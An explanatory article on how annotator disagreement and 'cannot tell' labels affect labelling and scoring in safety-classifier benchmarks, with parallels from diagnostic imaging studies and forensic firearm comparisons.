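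The clearest pattern concerned missing information. In a separate process, physicians had tagged some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained:

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |
| Only real medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |

Medical uncertainty made no difference to disagreement, perhaps because physicians can agree that the evidence is unclear and that a good response should admit it. Adding missing details to a conversation could make its labels more consistent. But these tags explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of the disagreement would probably remain.

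The data could not show how much of the rest was slips, because no physician graded the same case twice. Also, 94% of cases had exactly two graders, so most contested cases were 1-1 ties. A team that wants to sort its contested items later should collect at least three labels per item and some repeat labels from the same annotators.

### When adjudication settles an item

Many teams send contested items to a senior expert or ask the annotators to discuss them until they agree. Weber-Genzel and colleagues describe the usual version, in which any label that changes during the discussion counts as an error. This is reasonable when the adjudicator has evidence that the annotators lacked, such as a biopsy, the rest of a conversation or the text of the policy. Without new evidence, adjudication may only add another opinion.

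Cino and colleagues chose 190 of the 270 skin images because all their neural networks had misdiagnosed them. The dermatologists' diagnoses matched the data set's label 29.6% of the time on these images, compared with 66.2% on the 80 that all the networks had got right. This low agreement doesn't show that the labels were wrong. Tissue examination had confirmed the labels of 245 of the 254 misdiagnosed images for which the researchers could trace the label's source.

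In this harder group, the dermatologists' majority diagnosis was correct for only 31 of 58 melanomas and was an ordinary mole for 18. A team that replaced the data set's labels with the majority diagnosis would have recorded those 18 cancers as harmless. The images were unusually hard and the dermatologists couldn't examine the patients, but even with more than 20 years of experience each, their judgment was no substitute for the tissue examination. To avoid ties among the six, the researchers added another evaluation by the most experienced dermatologist. This is a sensible way to get a majority, but it adds no new facts about the lesion.

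For questions of judgment, the result can depend on who adjudicates. Chew and colleagues analysed the second round of VariErr, in which each annotator judged everyone's explanations. A typical judge accepted about 90% of them. The estimates imply that a judge one standard deviation stricter would accept about 77%, and one standard deviation more lenient about 97%. These figures are rough because there were only four judges, but the judges' strictness mattered far more than whose explanation they were judging. Some pairs of annotators also accepted each other's explanations more readily than others did.

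If annotators split 2-1 and an adjudicator sides with the dissenter, the vote becomes 2-2, but the reference label switches to the dissenter's choice because the adjudicator's opinion outweighs those of the two annotators in the majority. If 60% of qualified people would call a chatbot answer harmful and the rest would call it harmless, a randomly chosen adjudicator will call it harmless 40% of the time, and the test set will record either label as settled.

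Kraus and Kroll describe a type of task that falls between questions with one true answer and questions of judgment. A guideline can define these tasks well, but some items are still truly ambiguous, as in image classification. An adjudicator could reasonably correct annotators' mistakes and apply the guideline, but leave the votes unchanged on items the guideline doesn't cover.

### Removing items without distorting the test

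Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) removed a few contested items with unusual care when they built *HATECHECK*, a set of short messages for testing programs that detect hate speech. They wrote 3,901 messages, each meant to be clearly hateful or clearly not. They generated most of them from templates, so that the same sentence appeared with the names of different groups, such as women, Muslims or disabled people. Five trained annotators labelled each message, and their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.93.

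On 22 messages, fewer than four of the five annotators agreed with the label the researchers had intended. Dropping only those would have left some groups with fewer test messages than others. For example, if annotators disagreed about a sentence when it named immigrants but not when it named women, the test would lose the message about immigrants and keep the one about women. So the researchers removed all 173 messages made from the same templates as those 22, which left 3,728.

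The removal took out 6% of the non-hateful messages and 4% of the hateful ones, so the share of hateful messages barely changed, from 68.2% to 68.8%. Annotators could also flag a message as unrealistic. Twenty-three messages got one flag each, but none got two, so the researchers kept them all.

HateCheck was an easy case because annotators disagreed substantially on only 0.6% of the messages. The rate was low partly because the researchers had left out topics on which people lack a consensus, such as whether a joke is hateful, which one campaigner they interviewed called "a value judgment thing". A program's score on HateCheck is therefore no evidence of how well it handles jokes. Leaving out contested topics would work badly for the Arabic comments described earlier, because annotators split on about a third of them and removing whole groups of similar items would leave little to test.

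A team should set its rule for removing items before it sees any model's answers. Otherwise it can choose, even unintentionally, the rule that favours its own model. In the last section, dropping the contested answers changed which of two classifiers scored higher, so anyone who already knew the scores could have chosen the rule that put their preferred classifier ahead.

The choice of which items to keep should also not depend on the tested model's answers. Suppose a team looks for defective items only among the 12 answers that the classifier got wrong, and drops five. Accuracy rises from 88% to 93% (88 of 95). Some of the 88 items it got right may be just as defective, but nobody checked them. Model errors and human disagreement overlap, so selecting by one partly selects by the other. In the skin study, Fleiss' kappa among the dermatologists was 0.275 on the images the networks misdiagnosed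 and 0.456 on the others.

Using other models as filters is safer, but only if they don't take the test themselves. Chang and colleagues kept a pair of transcripts only when two language models both preferred the one labeled better. They flagged three of the 25 models they tested because those models had helped to generate or filter the pairs. A model that served as a filter has already agreed with the label on every pair in the test. The test has each model score one transcript at a time instead of comparing two, but a filter model probably still has an advantage.

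The team should also publish the removed items and the individual votes. Röttger and colleagues released the annotations for all 3,901 messages, including the 173 they removed. Other researchers can put those messages back, try a stricter cut-off or check whether the removal changed a comparison between models.

Finally, the team should report how the mix of categories changed, because removal can take out far more of one category than another, as it did with the "medium" blame labels in the moral judgment test. For the invented set, the team could report that it removed two of the 100 answers, one with a harmful majority and one with a harmless majority. It could add that relabelling changed three majority labels from harmful to harmless and one the other way. After both steps, 27 of the remaining 98 answers are harmful, compared with 30 of 100 before.

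## What a "cannot tell" label can mean

After the review, the annotators still disagreed about eight answers in the invented set. The team could keep a majority label for each or use a third label, "cannot tell". Other projects call this label "uncertain", "controversial", "sensitive" or "not interpretable". The names differ partly because the label can record four situations.

### Four situations, one label

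Sometimes a "cannot tell" label means that the annotator lacks knowledge someone else has. *SEA-Guard* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2026), a paper on safety classifiers for Southeast Asia, mentions the Songkran festival. Its ritual bathing comes at the beginning in Myanmar but at the end in Thailand, so starting with it would be inappropriate in Thailand. An annotator from elsewhere may not know whether a chatbot's advice to a Thai host is wrong, but a Thai annotator would. In such cases, asking another annotator can remove the doubt.

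At other times every annotator is sure, but they disagree with each other, as people may over the tweet that swears about covid-19. Collecting more labels would measure the disagreement more precisely but would not resolve it.

A "cannot tell" label can also mean that the item doesn't settle the question for anyone. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, uses a made-up bank statement in which a payment takes the balance from 2,450,000 to 2,325,000 rupees. If a stain covered the amount, a reader could work out from the balances that it was 125,000, but Lonkar does not count a value inferred from context as a successful reading of the page. If the question is what the page shows there, the right answer is "illegible". Lonkar wants data sets to record illegible values explicitly and separately from "missing" and "not applicable" ones.

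Finally, the answer can depend on which policy applies. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) wrote separate moderation rules and applied them to the same texts. The question "how do I kill a person and get away with it?" is unsafe under a rule against expressing harmful intentions. It is safe under a rule against giving practical guidance, because it asks for guidance rather than giving it. An annotator can apply either rule confidently, so "cannot tell" would only mean that nobody had said which one to use.

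Doubt and disagreement overlap only partly. In *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) showed five people 225 statements, each first with a photo's caption and later with the photo itself. The annotators decided whether each statement followed from the caption or photo, contradicted it or did neither, and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. Average confidence was lower on 3-2 splits than on unanimous items, but still fairly high: 4.67 versus 5.39 with captions, and 4.76 versus 5.41 with photos.

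The photos also show that missing information and disagreement are different problems. A photo contains details that its caption leaves out, yet when people saw the photo, disagreement fell on 63 of the statements and rose on 85. The extra detail settled some questions but gave people something new to interpret in others.

In the invented set, three confident annotators split 2-1 on one answer, and three unsure annotators all choose "cannot tell" on another. Filtering for split votes will find only the first answer, and counting "cannot tell" votes will find only the second.

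### Giving annotators the option

The most direct way to create the class is to give annotators a button for it. Schwirten, Scholz and colleagues (2024), in *Ambiguous Annotations*, studied street photos for training self-driving cars. For each figure in a photo, the question was whether it was a human being, with "yes", "no" and "?" as the possible answers. The researchers combined the answers into one score:

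*ambiguity = 1 − (share who answered yes or no) × 2 × |share of yes among those answers − 1/2|*

If everyone chooses "?", ambiguity is 1. These are the scores for some possible answers from ten annotators:

| Answers | Ambiguity |
|---|---|
| 10 yes | 0 |
| 8 yes, 2 no | 0.4 |
| 6 yes, 4 "?" | 0.4 |
| 5 yes, 5 no | 1 |
| 10 "?" | 1 |

The score doesn't distinguish annotators who confidently disagree from annotators who are all unsure. This matters little if a team only wants to set aside difficult figures, as Schwirten and colleagues did, using answers they estimated with a model instead of collecting. But a team that puts every figure scoring above some threshold into a "cannot tell" class can't use the score to separate the two cases.

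Schwirten and colleagues describe two sources of ambiguity in such photos. The figure may be blurred, distant or hidden behind something, or it may fall between two definitions, such as "pedestrian" and "rider". A common rule is that anyone with a foot on the ground is a pedestrian. This settles how to label a cyclist waiting at a traffic light, unless the photo doesn't show the foot. An annotator who presses "?" could therefore be unsure about the rule or unable to see the detail the rule depends on.

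Separate buttons or questions can distinguish these reasons. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical device in research papers, annotators marked each use as annoying or legitimate, "unsure" if they couldn't decide, or "garbled" if text extraction had made it unreadable. In *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), annotators first said whether a chatbot conversation was comprehensible and whether they were familiar with its topic, then answered each safety question about it with "yes", "no" or "unsure".

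The guideline in *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) has two marks for sentences that express an emotion or judgment. Annotators mark a sentence "ambiguous" if more than one category seems to apply, and also tick the categories they are considering. They mark it "uncertain" if they doubt their own choice.

Annotators can also record doubt and still choose a label. In *Adverse Event Extraction from Discharge Summaries* (2025), they can add a "low confidence" mark to their label. If a hospital letter says that a woman broke her leg in a fall, they label it a hip fracture and add the mark, because the letter doesn't say which part of the leg broke. They also use the mark for unusual descriptions, such as hallucinations in a patient with delirium, so it too mixes two reasons. But the team still has the annotator's best guess, which a "cannot tell" label alone would not record.

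### Deriving the class from votes or scores

A team without a "cannot tell" button can derive the class from the votes. The simplest rule labels every item without a unanimous vote "cannot tell". The invented set of 100 would then have 20 harmful answers, 60 harmless ones and 20 labelled "cannot tell". This rule misses items on which unsure annotators happened to guess the same way. It also misses many disputed answers, because three annotators often all agree on an answer that others would label differently.

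If annotators can choose "unsure", the rule for combining votes has to cover that choice too. *UrduMMLU* (2026), a multiple-choice test in Urdu, assigned two annotators to each question. A question got a reference answer only if both responded, neither chose "unsure" and their answers matched. Zhang and colleagues had five annotators and used the most common label. They left an item out of the comparison with the majority if that label was "uncertain" or there was a tie. One "unsure" vote was therefore enough to remove an Urdu question, while in Zhang and colleagues' study four annotators who agreed on another label would outvote one who chose "uncertain".

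SEA-Guard's third class, "sensitive", is the middle of an ordered scale. Tasawong and colleagues had a language model judge each prompt or response ten times, reasoning afresh each time and choosing "safe", "sensitive", "harmful" or one of the two steps between them. They gave these five steps evenly spaced scores, from 0 for "safe" to 1 for "harmful", and averaged the ten scores. They labelled the text safe if the average was below 0.33, harmful if it was above 0.66 and sensitive if it was in between.

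A text averages 0.5 if all ten runs choose "sensitive", and also if five choose "safe" and five choose "harmful". Both texts get the same final label, although the first is consistently judged borderline and the second gets contradictory judgments. A team that kept the ten separate scores could tell them apart. The runs also come from one model, so the average reflects how much that model varies, which may differ from how much people would disagree. When 32 native speakers checked 100 samples each, they found the safety labels correct in about 92% of cases, but that figure covers all the labels together.

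### Using disagreement between models

Other teams create the class by comparing models. Qwen (2025), the team behind Alibaba's language models, describes one method in its *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*. Qwen3Guard is a guard model, which checks users' prompts and a chatbot's responses for harmful content. It has a "controversial" class for content whose harmfulness depends on context or is "subject to disagreement across different applications". The team had more than a million training examples but few that were already labelled controversial, so it produced more in four steps:

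1. It split the training examples into two halves, A and B.
2. It trained two models on half A, with different ratios of safe to unsafe examples. This made one model stricter than the other.
3. Both models labelled half B. If one called an example safe and the other called it unsafe, the example became "controversial".
4. The team then swapped the halves, training two models on B and using them to label A.

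Splitting the data into halves matters because a model that labels its own training examples may just repeat the labels it memorised. The team then split the data again and used a larger model to help correct remaining label errors.

The "controversial" label is defined in terms of policy, but the procedure finds examples near the border between safe and unsafe. These are often, but not always, the same examples, since a stricter platform will ban more of the borderline content. The question about getting away with murder is unsafe under one of Zhang and colleagues' rules and safe under another, but a strict and a loose model could easily both label it unsafe. Llama 3.1, one of the four language models they tested, labeled it unsafe even under the rule about practical guidance.

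When the rules on intention and guidance required opposite labels for a text from a real chatbot conversation, the four models got both labels right only 6% to 17% of the time. The reference labels came from a formula applied to another model's ratings, though they matched the human majority on 84% of a sample for intention and 98% for guidance. If models tend to merge two policies into a general sense of harm, comparing a strict model with a loose one will miss many items whose correct label depends on the policy.

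In *SafeAtlas-VL*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared three guard models on requests and responses about images. Qwen3Guard had three possible answers and the other two models could answer only safe or unsafe, which gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations. The researchers sorted these into five levels: "safe core", "safe leaning disputed", "boundary uncertain", "unsafe leaning disputed" and "unsafe core". The two core levels require all three models to agree. The researchers placed the other combinations by checking how often each one turned out to be unsafe in examples from two existing data sets.

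They then showed people pairs of items and asked which was riskier. When the items were one level apart, people chose the higher-level item 61.8% of the time, called it a tie 22.4% of the time and chose the lower-level item 15.8% of the time. When the gap was two or more levels, they chose the higher-level item 80.2% of the time and the lower-level item 5.8% of the time. This is good evidence that the levels are in the right order, but the test compared risk, so it is not evidence that people are unsure or divided about items in the middle level.

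Models can also disagree about items that aren't borderline. Qwen3Guard processes only text, while the other two guards also process the image, so it may disagree with them when a harmless-sounding question accompanies a dangerous image. A team that uses model disagreement should therefore have people label a sample from the middle class to see how much of it they find unclear.

### What the option does to kappa

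A "cannot tell" option also changes the agreement figures, by an amount that depends on whether the team counts it as a category or as a missing label. Suppose the annotators of the invented set had this option and used it only on the 20 contested answers. The table gives Fleiss' kappa with "cannot tell" counted as a category, and Krippendorff's alpha, which allows missing labels, with it counted as missing.

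| What happens on the 20 answers | As a category | As missing |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses the button, and the votes stay 2-1 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| The dissenter chooses "cannot tell" | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| One annotator chooses "cannot tell", and the other two disagree | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| All three choose "cannot tell" | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the second row, treating "cannot tell" as missing produces perfect agreement because it excludes the only annotators who might have disagreed. In the last row, the annotators agree completely that they can't answer a fifth of the questions. A reader needs both figures, along with how often annotators used the label.

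*Beyond the Keyword* (Ibrahim, Bessghaier and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement with and without the "not interpretable" label. Two annotators sorted 1,000 Arabic posts containing a word for anxiety into five uses of the word, such as personal feelings or political worry, plus "not interpretable". Cohen's kappa was 0.378 with all six labels and 0.514 on the 513 posts that both annotators had placed in one of the five main categories. The researchers use the higher figure to show where the disagreement lies, not to estimate the agreement a better guideline would achieve.

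In 298 of the two annotators' 489 disagreements, only one of them had chosen the "not interpretable" label. The label covered advertisements, readable posts on other subjects, posts with too little context and posts nobody could understand. One annotator used it 380 times and the other 296, but they both used it on only 189 posts.

Even when both annotators chose "not interpretable", they were often wrong under the guideline. Two of the researchers later reviewed every post and changed the label on 96 of the 189 that both annotators had called "not interpretable", compared with 24 of the 322 where they had agreed on another category. More than half of the 96 belonged under political worry and had been mislabelled because the guideline gave overlapping instructions about news reports. The reviewers had seen the original labels, so this was not an independent check, but it shows that agreement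 on a catch-all label doesn't prove an item is unclear. Ibrahim and colleagues have since split the label into four subtypes.

A team can safely treat "cannot tell" as missing when annotators seldom use it. In *CyberDualEval* (2026), a test of whether language models give dangerous help with hacking, three annotators rated items on an ordered scale and chose "uncertain" for 24 of 1,290 labels. "Uncertain" has no natural place on such a scale, and dropping under 2% of the labels can't change agreement much. Zhang and colleagues left out pairs in which both annotators chose "uncertain" and counted a disagreement when only one did, so two annotators who both found a text unclear didn't count as agreeing.

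### Annotators who avoid hard decisions

Teams worry that annotators will choose "cannot tell" to avoid thinking, as survey researchers have long worried about "don't know" and "no opinion" options. Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues (2002), in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*, analysed nine experiments in three household surveys. People with the least education and those who put little effort into the survey were the most likely to choose the option, and people chose it more often for later questions. Answers were no less consistent over time without the option, so the researchers concluded that offering it may hide real opinions.

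Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, also found a benefit to offering a "don't know" option. They asked 4,810 Americans about eight policies and randomly chose who would see the option. Those who saw it gave fewer opinions but were more confident in the ones they gave. Without the option, some people apparently guess. One participant who had to choose a position on the estate tax called the answer "forced and therefore invalid".

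Both effects probably occur in labelling too. In *Millionaire* (2018), crowd workers who could skip questions gave very few wrong answers about speech clips, because most of them skipped the hard clips and answered several easy ones. The labels looked excellent, but a test set built from them would contain few hard clips.

A "cannot tell" label can also reflect how workers are paid. *Crowdsourcing with Unsure Option* (2016) argues that workers should be paid for choosing "unsure", since otherwise an honest worker loses money by admitting doubt. But if "unsure" pays the same as an answer, a careless worker can earn money faster by always choosing it. Including clear items with known answers, and counting "cannot tell" on those as a mistake, would expose such workers. A similar problem exists in forensic science, where studies of firearm examiners commonly treat "inconclusive" as a non-error,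 according to *The Neglected Error* (2024). This can make error rates look lower than they are.

Guidelines can limit overuse of the "uncertain" label. Zhang and colleagues told annotators to choose it only when a text was "genuinely ambiguous". *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* asks for a short note with every "uncertain" mark, so the mark is no longer the quickest choice and the team can use the note to identify the kind of doubt. A team can also ask for a best guess along with the doubt, as in the comparison of customer service transcripts, which used "guess", "leaning" and "certain" ratings. The team then has a full set of votes for calculating kappa and can decide later which items belong in the "cannot tell" class.

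## Accuracy when "cannot tell" is an allowed answer

If some items in a test set have "cannot tell" as their reference label, the classifier needs to be able to give that answer too. Its accuracy then depends on whether the team counts the items it leaves undecided as errors, counts them as correct or excludes them.

### One table, four scores

Take the invented set of 100 chatbot answers in its original form, before any relabelling, with the 20 contested answers as a third reference class. The classifier gives these answers:

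| Reference label | Classifier: harmful | Classifier: harmless | Classifier: cannot tell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | 17 | 1 | 2 | 20 |
| **Harmless** | 1 | 56 | 3 | 60 |
| **Cannot tell** | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |

Without the new option, the classifier was right on 76 of the 80 clear items. It now answers "cannot tell" on five of them, three it would have got right and two it would have got wrong.

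A team could report any of these scores:

| Score | Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-way accuracy | (17 + 56 + 10) / 100 | 83% | How often does the classifier choose the reference class out of the three? |
| Accuracy on the clear items it answered | (17 + 56) / 75 | 97.3% | When it gives a definite answer on a clear item, how often is it right? |
| Accuracy on all clear items, with "cannot tell" as an error | (17 + 56) / 80 | 91.3% | How often does a clear item get the right definite answer? |
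| Coverage | (100 − 15) / 100 | 85% | How many items does the classifier decide by itself? |

Three-way accuracy counts all 17 mismatches equally. Only two are reversals, where the classifier labeled a harmful answer harmless or the other way round. In five others it answered "cannot tell" on a clear item, and in the remaining ten it gave a definite answer on a contested item. Some of those ten may be clear items that one annotator mislabeled.

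A classifier could raise the 97.3% to 100% by answering only the ten most obvious items, so readers also need the coverage on the 80 uncontested items, which is 75/80, or 93.8%. Multiplying 97.3% by 93.8% gives the 91.3%. Higher coverage of all 100 items isn't always better. A classifier that matched every reference label would cover only 80% of them, because it would answer "cannot tell" on the 20 contested items.

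### Strict and loose

A platform with human reviewers can send them the 15 undecided answers, and then the 97.3% and the coverage are the scores it needs. A platform without reviewers has to show or block each answer, so it must map "cannot tell" to one of the other two labels. Qwen, whose guard model has a "controversial" class, calls the mapping to harmful "strict" and the mapping to harmless "loose". In the invented set they compare as follows:

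| | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| Clear harmful answers caught | 19 of 20 (95%) | 17 of 20 (85%) |
| False alarms on clear harmless answers | 4 of 60 (6.7%) | 1 of 60 (1.7%) |
| Contested answers blocked | 15 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

On the clear items, the strict mapping catches two more harmful answers and raises three more false alarms. It is the better choice if missing a harmful answer is more than 1.5 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. That break-even point depends on how common harmful answers are. If they made up 1% of 10,000 clear answers, the strict mapping would catch 10 more of them and raise 495 more false alarms, so a miss would have to be about 50 times as bad as a false alarm to justify it.

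The mapping also interacts with the policy behind the test. Suppose two teams build tests from the same 100 answers. One has a strict policy and labels all 20 contested answers harmful, and the other has a permissive policy and labels them harmless. The classifier's F1 would be:

| Test | Strict mapping | Loose mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Contested answers labelled harmful | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Contested answers labelled harmless | 0.66 | 0.79 |
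| Average | 0.76 | 0.74 |

A developer who picked the better mapping for each test would report an average of 0.83, higher than the average from using either mapping on both tests.

### Qwen3Guard's average

Qwen's results follow this pattern. The table gives F1, multiplied by 100, for the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard on seven collections of English prompts. PolyGuard, in the last column, has the highest average of the seven rival guard models that Qwen tested.

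| Benchmark | Qwen3Guard, strict | Qwen3Guard, loose | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 | 71.5 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 | 74.1 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 | 90.3 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 | 86.3 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 97.4 | 100.0 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 98.5 | 98.7 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 | 88.1 |
| Average | 86.2 | 86.3 | 87.0 |

Qwen reports an average of 90.0 for Qwen3Guard, three points ahead of PolyGuard. That average uses the better mode for each benchmark, which was loose for ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation and strict for the other five. With either mode used throughout, Qwen3Guard is slightly behind PolyGuard, about level with WildGuard (85.8) and ahead of the other five models (70.0 to 82.9). The smallest version, with 0.6 billion parameters, drops from a reported 88.1 to 84.7 in strict mode and 84.6 in loose mode.

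Qwen discloses how it calculated the average and has a reason for the method. Benchmark makers follow different policies, especially for prompts. Some accept a borderline prompt because they expect the chatbot to respond safely, while others want to block the prompt before it reaches the chatbot. A company that uses Qwen3Guard knows which policy it prefers and can set the mode to match. On this view, the 90.0 estimates how well the model works for a company that has chosen the right mode.

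Qwen chose each mode by looking at the test scores, which weakens this argument. A company would have to choose without any scores, or label a sample of its own prompts to find out which mode suits them. The rival models had a single setting for all seven benchmarks, and some might also improve if their developers could adjust the boundary between safe and unsafe for each one.

Qwen also trained a 4-billion-parameter version without the third label, which averaged 85.8 on the English prompts. With the third label, and before a final round of label correction, the same-sized model averaged 85.6 in strict mode and 85.1 in loose mode, but 89.4 with the better mode for each benchmark. So the third label didn't improve the average in either fixed mode, but it let users choose between modes, which helps when they choose the right one. On ToxicChat, loose mode scored 80.9 and the two-label model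 71.1, while on Aegis, loose mode scored 75.3 and the two-label model 86.1.

The choice of mode matters much less when the model judges chatbots' responses than when it judges users' prompts. On seven collections of English responses, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 83.6 in strict mode and 82.4 in loose mode, and the reported average was 83.9. The best rival, WildGuard, averaged 79.9, so Qwen3Guard's lead on responses doesn't depend on how Qwen chose the mode.

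On RTP-LX, a set of prompts in 40 languages, the strict mode averaged 85.0 and the loose mode about 49. A team that had chosen the loose mode because of its ToxicChat score would have had a poor filter for most of these languages.

### Inconclusive scans

Medical researchers have argued about inconclusive results for decades. The usual table for a diagnostic test has four cells, for positive and negative results in people with and without the disease. It has no place for a scan that is too blurred to read or is neither clearly positive nor clearly negative. In 1987, Simel and colleagues proposed a six-cell table with an extra row for inconclusive results (described in Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf, 2023, *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*). Schuetz and colleagues later added a column for patients whose reference test was also inconclusive, making nine cells. The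 invented set needs all nine because annotators can be undecided too. In medicine, the extra column is often nearly empty because the reference test is a biopsy or an invasive examination that usually gives an answer.

Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues (2013), in *Diagnostic accuracy studies*, use a real six-cell table, from a study of CT scans for bladder cancer:

| Scan result | Cancer | No cancer |
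|---|---|---|
| Positive | 130 | 1 |
| Inconclusive | 10 | 101 |
| Negative | 8 | 497 |

Leaving out the 111 inconclusive scans makes the test look very accurate. Its sensitivity, the share of people with cancer whose scan was positive, is 130/138 (94%), and its specificity, the share of people without cancer whose scan was negative, is 497/498 (nearly 100%). Shinkins and colleagues call this approach "unfortunately common" and say that researchers can rarely justify it. One remedy is to also report "test yield" (the same as coverage), which is the share of scans with a definite result (85%), and "effectiveness", which is the share of all scans with a correct definite result (84%). But readers may ignore unfamiliar figures, and researchers who pool many studies usually use only sensitivity and specificity.

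Shinkins and colleagues would rather group inconclusive results by what doctors will do with them. The scan in the study was a possible replacement for examining the bladder with a flexible camera. Missing a cancer is so serious that patients with an inconclusive scan would still need a further examination with a rigid instrument, so their results belong with the positives. Under this strict mapping, sensitivity is 95%, but specificity falls to 83%, and the share of people with a positive result who have cancer falls from 99% to 58%. A doctor can use the 58% to estimate how many patients would have an unnecessary further examination.

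Inconclusive scans also contained information about the disease. Only 9% of patients with one had cancer, compared with 20% of all patients. A team that discards these results, or treats them as uninformative, loses that information.

Another approach, "intention to diagnose", counts every inconclusive result as an error, either a false negative if the patient has the disease or a false positive if not. Schuetz, Schlattmann and Dewey (2012) recommended this rule in *A 3-by-2 Table with an Intention-to-Diagnose Approach*. They reviewed studies comparing CT scans of the heart's arteries with conventional angiography, in which doctors thread a tube into the arteries and take X-rays. Of 120 suitable studies, only 26, with 2,298 patients, contained enough detail to calculate accuracy both under this rule and with unreadable scans excluded. Excluding those scans gave a pooled sensitivity of 98.2%,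 and a positive scan raised the odds of disease 9.1-fold. Under intention to diagnose, the figures were 92.7% and 4.4-fold.

Ma, Suri and Chu (2014) disagreed in *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects*, which treats unreadable scans as missing data. If a scan's readability is unrelated to what it would have shown, both among people with the disease and among people without it, the readable scans are a fair sample of each group, and leaving out the others gives the right sensitivity and specificity. In simulations that met this condition, with a tenth of all results missing, intention to diagnose underestimated both figures by about 12%.

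They also recalculated the 26 heart studies with each method. This table puts their results beside the same calculations for the bladder scans:

| Treatment of inconclusive scans | Bladder: sensitivity | Bladder: specificity | Heart: sensitivity | Heart: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 94% | 100% | 98% | 87% |
| Counted as positive | 95% | 83% | 98% | 76% |
| Counted as negative | 88% | 100% | 92% | 89% |
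| Intention to diagnose | 88% | 83% | 92% | 76% |

Intention to diagnose combines the lower sensitivity of one mapping with the lower specificity of the other. No hospital could get both values, because it would have to treat the same inconclusive scan as negative in sick patients and positive in healthy ones. Stahlmann and colleagues describe the method as a way to find the lower bounds of sensitivity and specificity, which is probably its best use.

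Whether leaving out the unreadable scans is fair depends on why they are unreadable. If a patient moved or a machine failed, Ma and colleagues' assumption is reasonable. But Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021) point out in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* that unreadable heart scans are especially common where the arteries contain calcium deposits. If calcium also makes scans more likely to be misread, the readable scans are the easier ones, and the usual score is too high. The assumption makes even less sense for a readable but borderline scan, which has no missing result to recover.

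A classifier's "cannot tell" answers are rarely missing at random, because it tends to give them on items it would get wrong. In the invented set, the classifier would have been right on three of the five clear items it left undecided, compared with 73 of the 75 it answered. Leaving out the five raises its accuracy on clear items from 95% to 97.3%, although the classifier is no better at recognising harmful answers. Intention to diagnose gives 91.3%, which underestimates how accurate the classifier would be if it had to answer.

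### Inconclusive bullets

The dispute is sharper in forensic science because American judges consider a method's error rate when they decide whether to admit expert evidence. Firearms examiners compare the marks on bullets or cartridge cases and conclude that the same gun fired them (an identification), that different guns did (an elimination) or that the comparison is inconclusive.

In *Accuracy, Repeatability, and Reproducibility of Firearm Comparisons Part 1* (2021), Chumbley, Morris and colleagues tested 173 examiners for the FBI. The researchers knew which gun had fired each bullet. The examiners' conclusions on bullets were:

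| | Identification | Inconclusive | Elimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same gun | 1,076 | 288 | 41 |
| Different guns | 20 | 1,861 | 961 |

Just over half of the comparisons were inconclusive. The error rates depend almost entirely on what the researchers do with them:

| How inconclusive answers count | Errors, same gun | Errors, different guns |
|---|---|---|
| As correct | 2.9% | 0.7% |
| Not at all | 3.7% | 2.0% |
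| As eliminations | 23.4% | 0.7% |
| As errors | 23.4% | 66.2% |

The 0.7% is the rate at which examiners wrongly linked a bullet to a gun. The journal version, *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022), gives a similar figure, 0.656%, after allowing for differences between examiners. Ten of the 173 examiners made all 20 of these errors.

Chumbley and colleagues argue that an inconclusive answer is often the right one. Each shot leaves slightly different marks, and sometimes there are too few marks to support a conclusion. The examiners also didn't have the gun or know how many shots separated the bullets, as they would in a real case. The number of shots matters because guns wear. Some laboratories do not let examiners declare an elimination without such details. One examiner reported hesitating to eliminate a bullet despite being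 very confident that it came from a different gun.

This comment suggests that examiners who answered "inconclusive" sometimes had an opinion. They could choose among three kinds of inconclusive answer, and 745 of the 1,861 inconclusive answers for different guns leaned towards elimination. When Chumbley and colleagues counted these as eliminations, the share of correct answers for different guns rose from 34% to 60%. This calculation would not have been possible with a single "cannot tell" label.

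Albright and Scurich argue in *A call for open science in forensics* (2024) that the low error rates are misleading, because examiners who leave out the hard comparisons will naturally do well on the rest. They call the rates products of "circular reasoning". Prosecutors have nevertheless used the low rates to get firearms evidence admitted in criminal trials.

*How to make better forensic decisions* uses two thresholds to explain the problem. An examiner in effect places each pair of bullets on a scale of similarity. The examiner reports an identification above an upper threshold, an elimination below a lower one, and an inconclusive result in between. By moving the thresholds further apart, an examiner can make fewer errors without becoming better at comparing bullets.

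A similar dispute arose over handwriting. *Reply to Kukucka* (Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues, 2022) answered a critic's charge that the researchers had effectively counted inconclusive answers as correct. It said that these answers did not count as errors in their error rates or as correct in their rates of correct answers. Both sides have a point, because an inconclusive answer that is in the total but not among the errors affects the error rate exactly as a correct answer would, but it also lowers the rate of correct answers. The error rate could therefore mislead a court that hears it alone, though not a reader who sees both rates.

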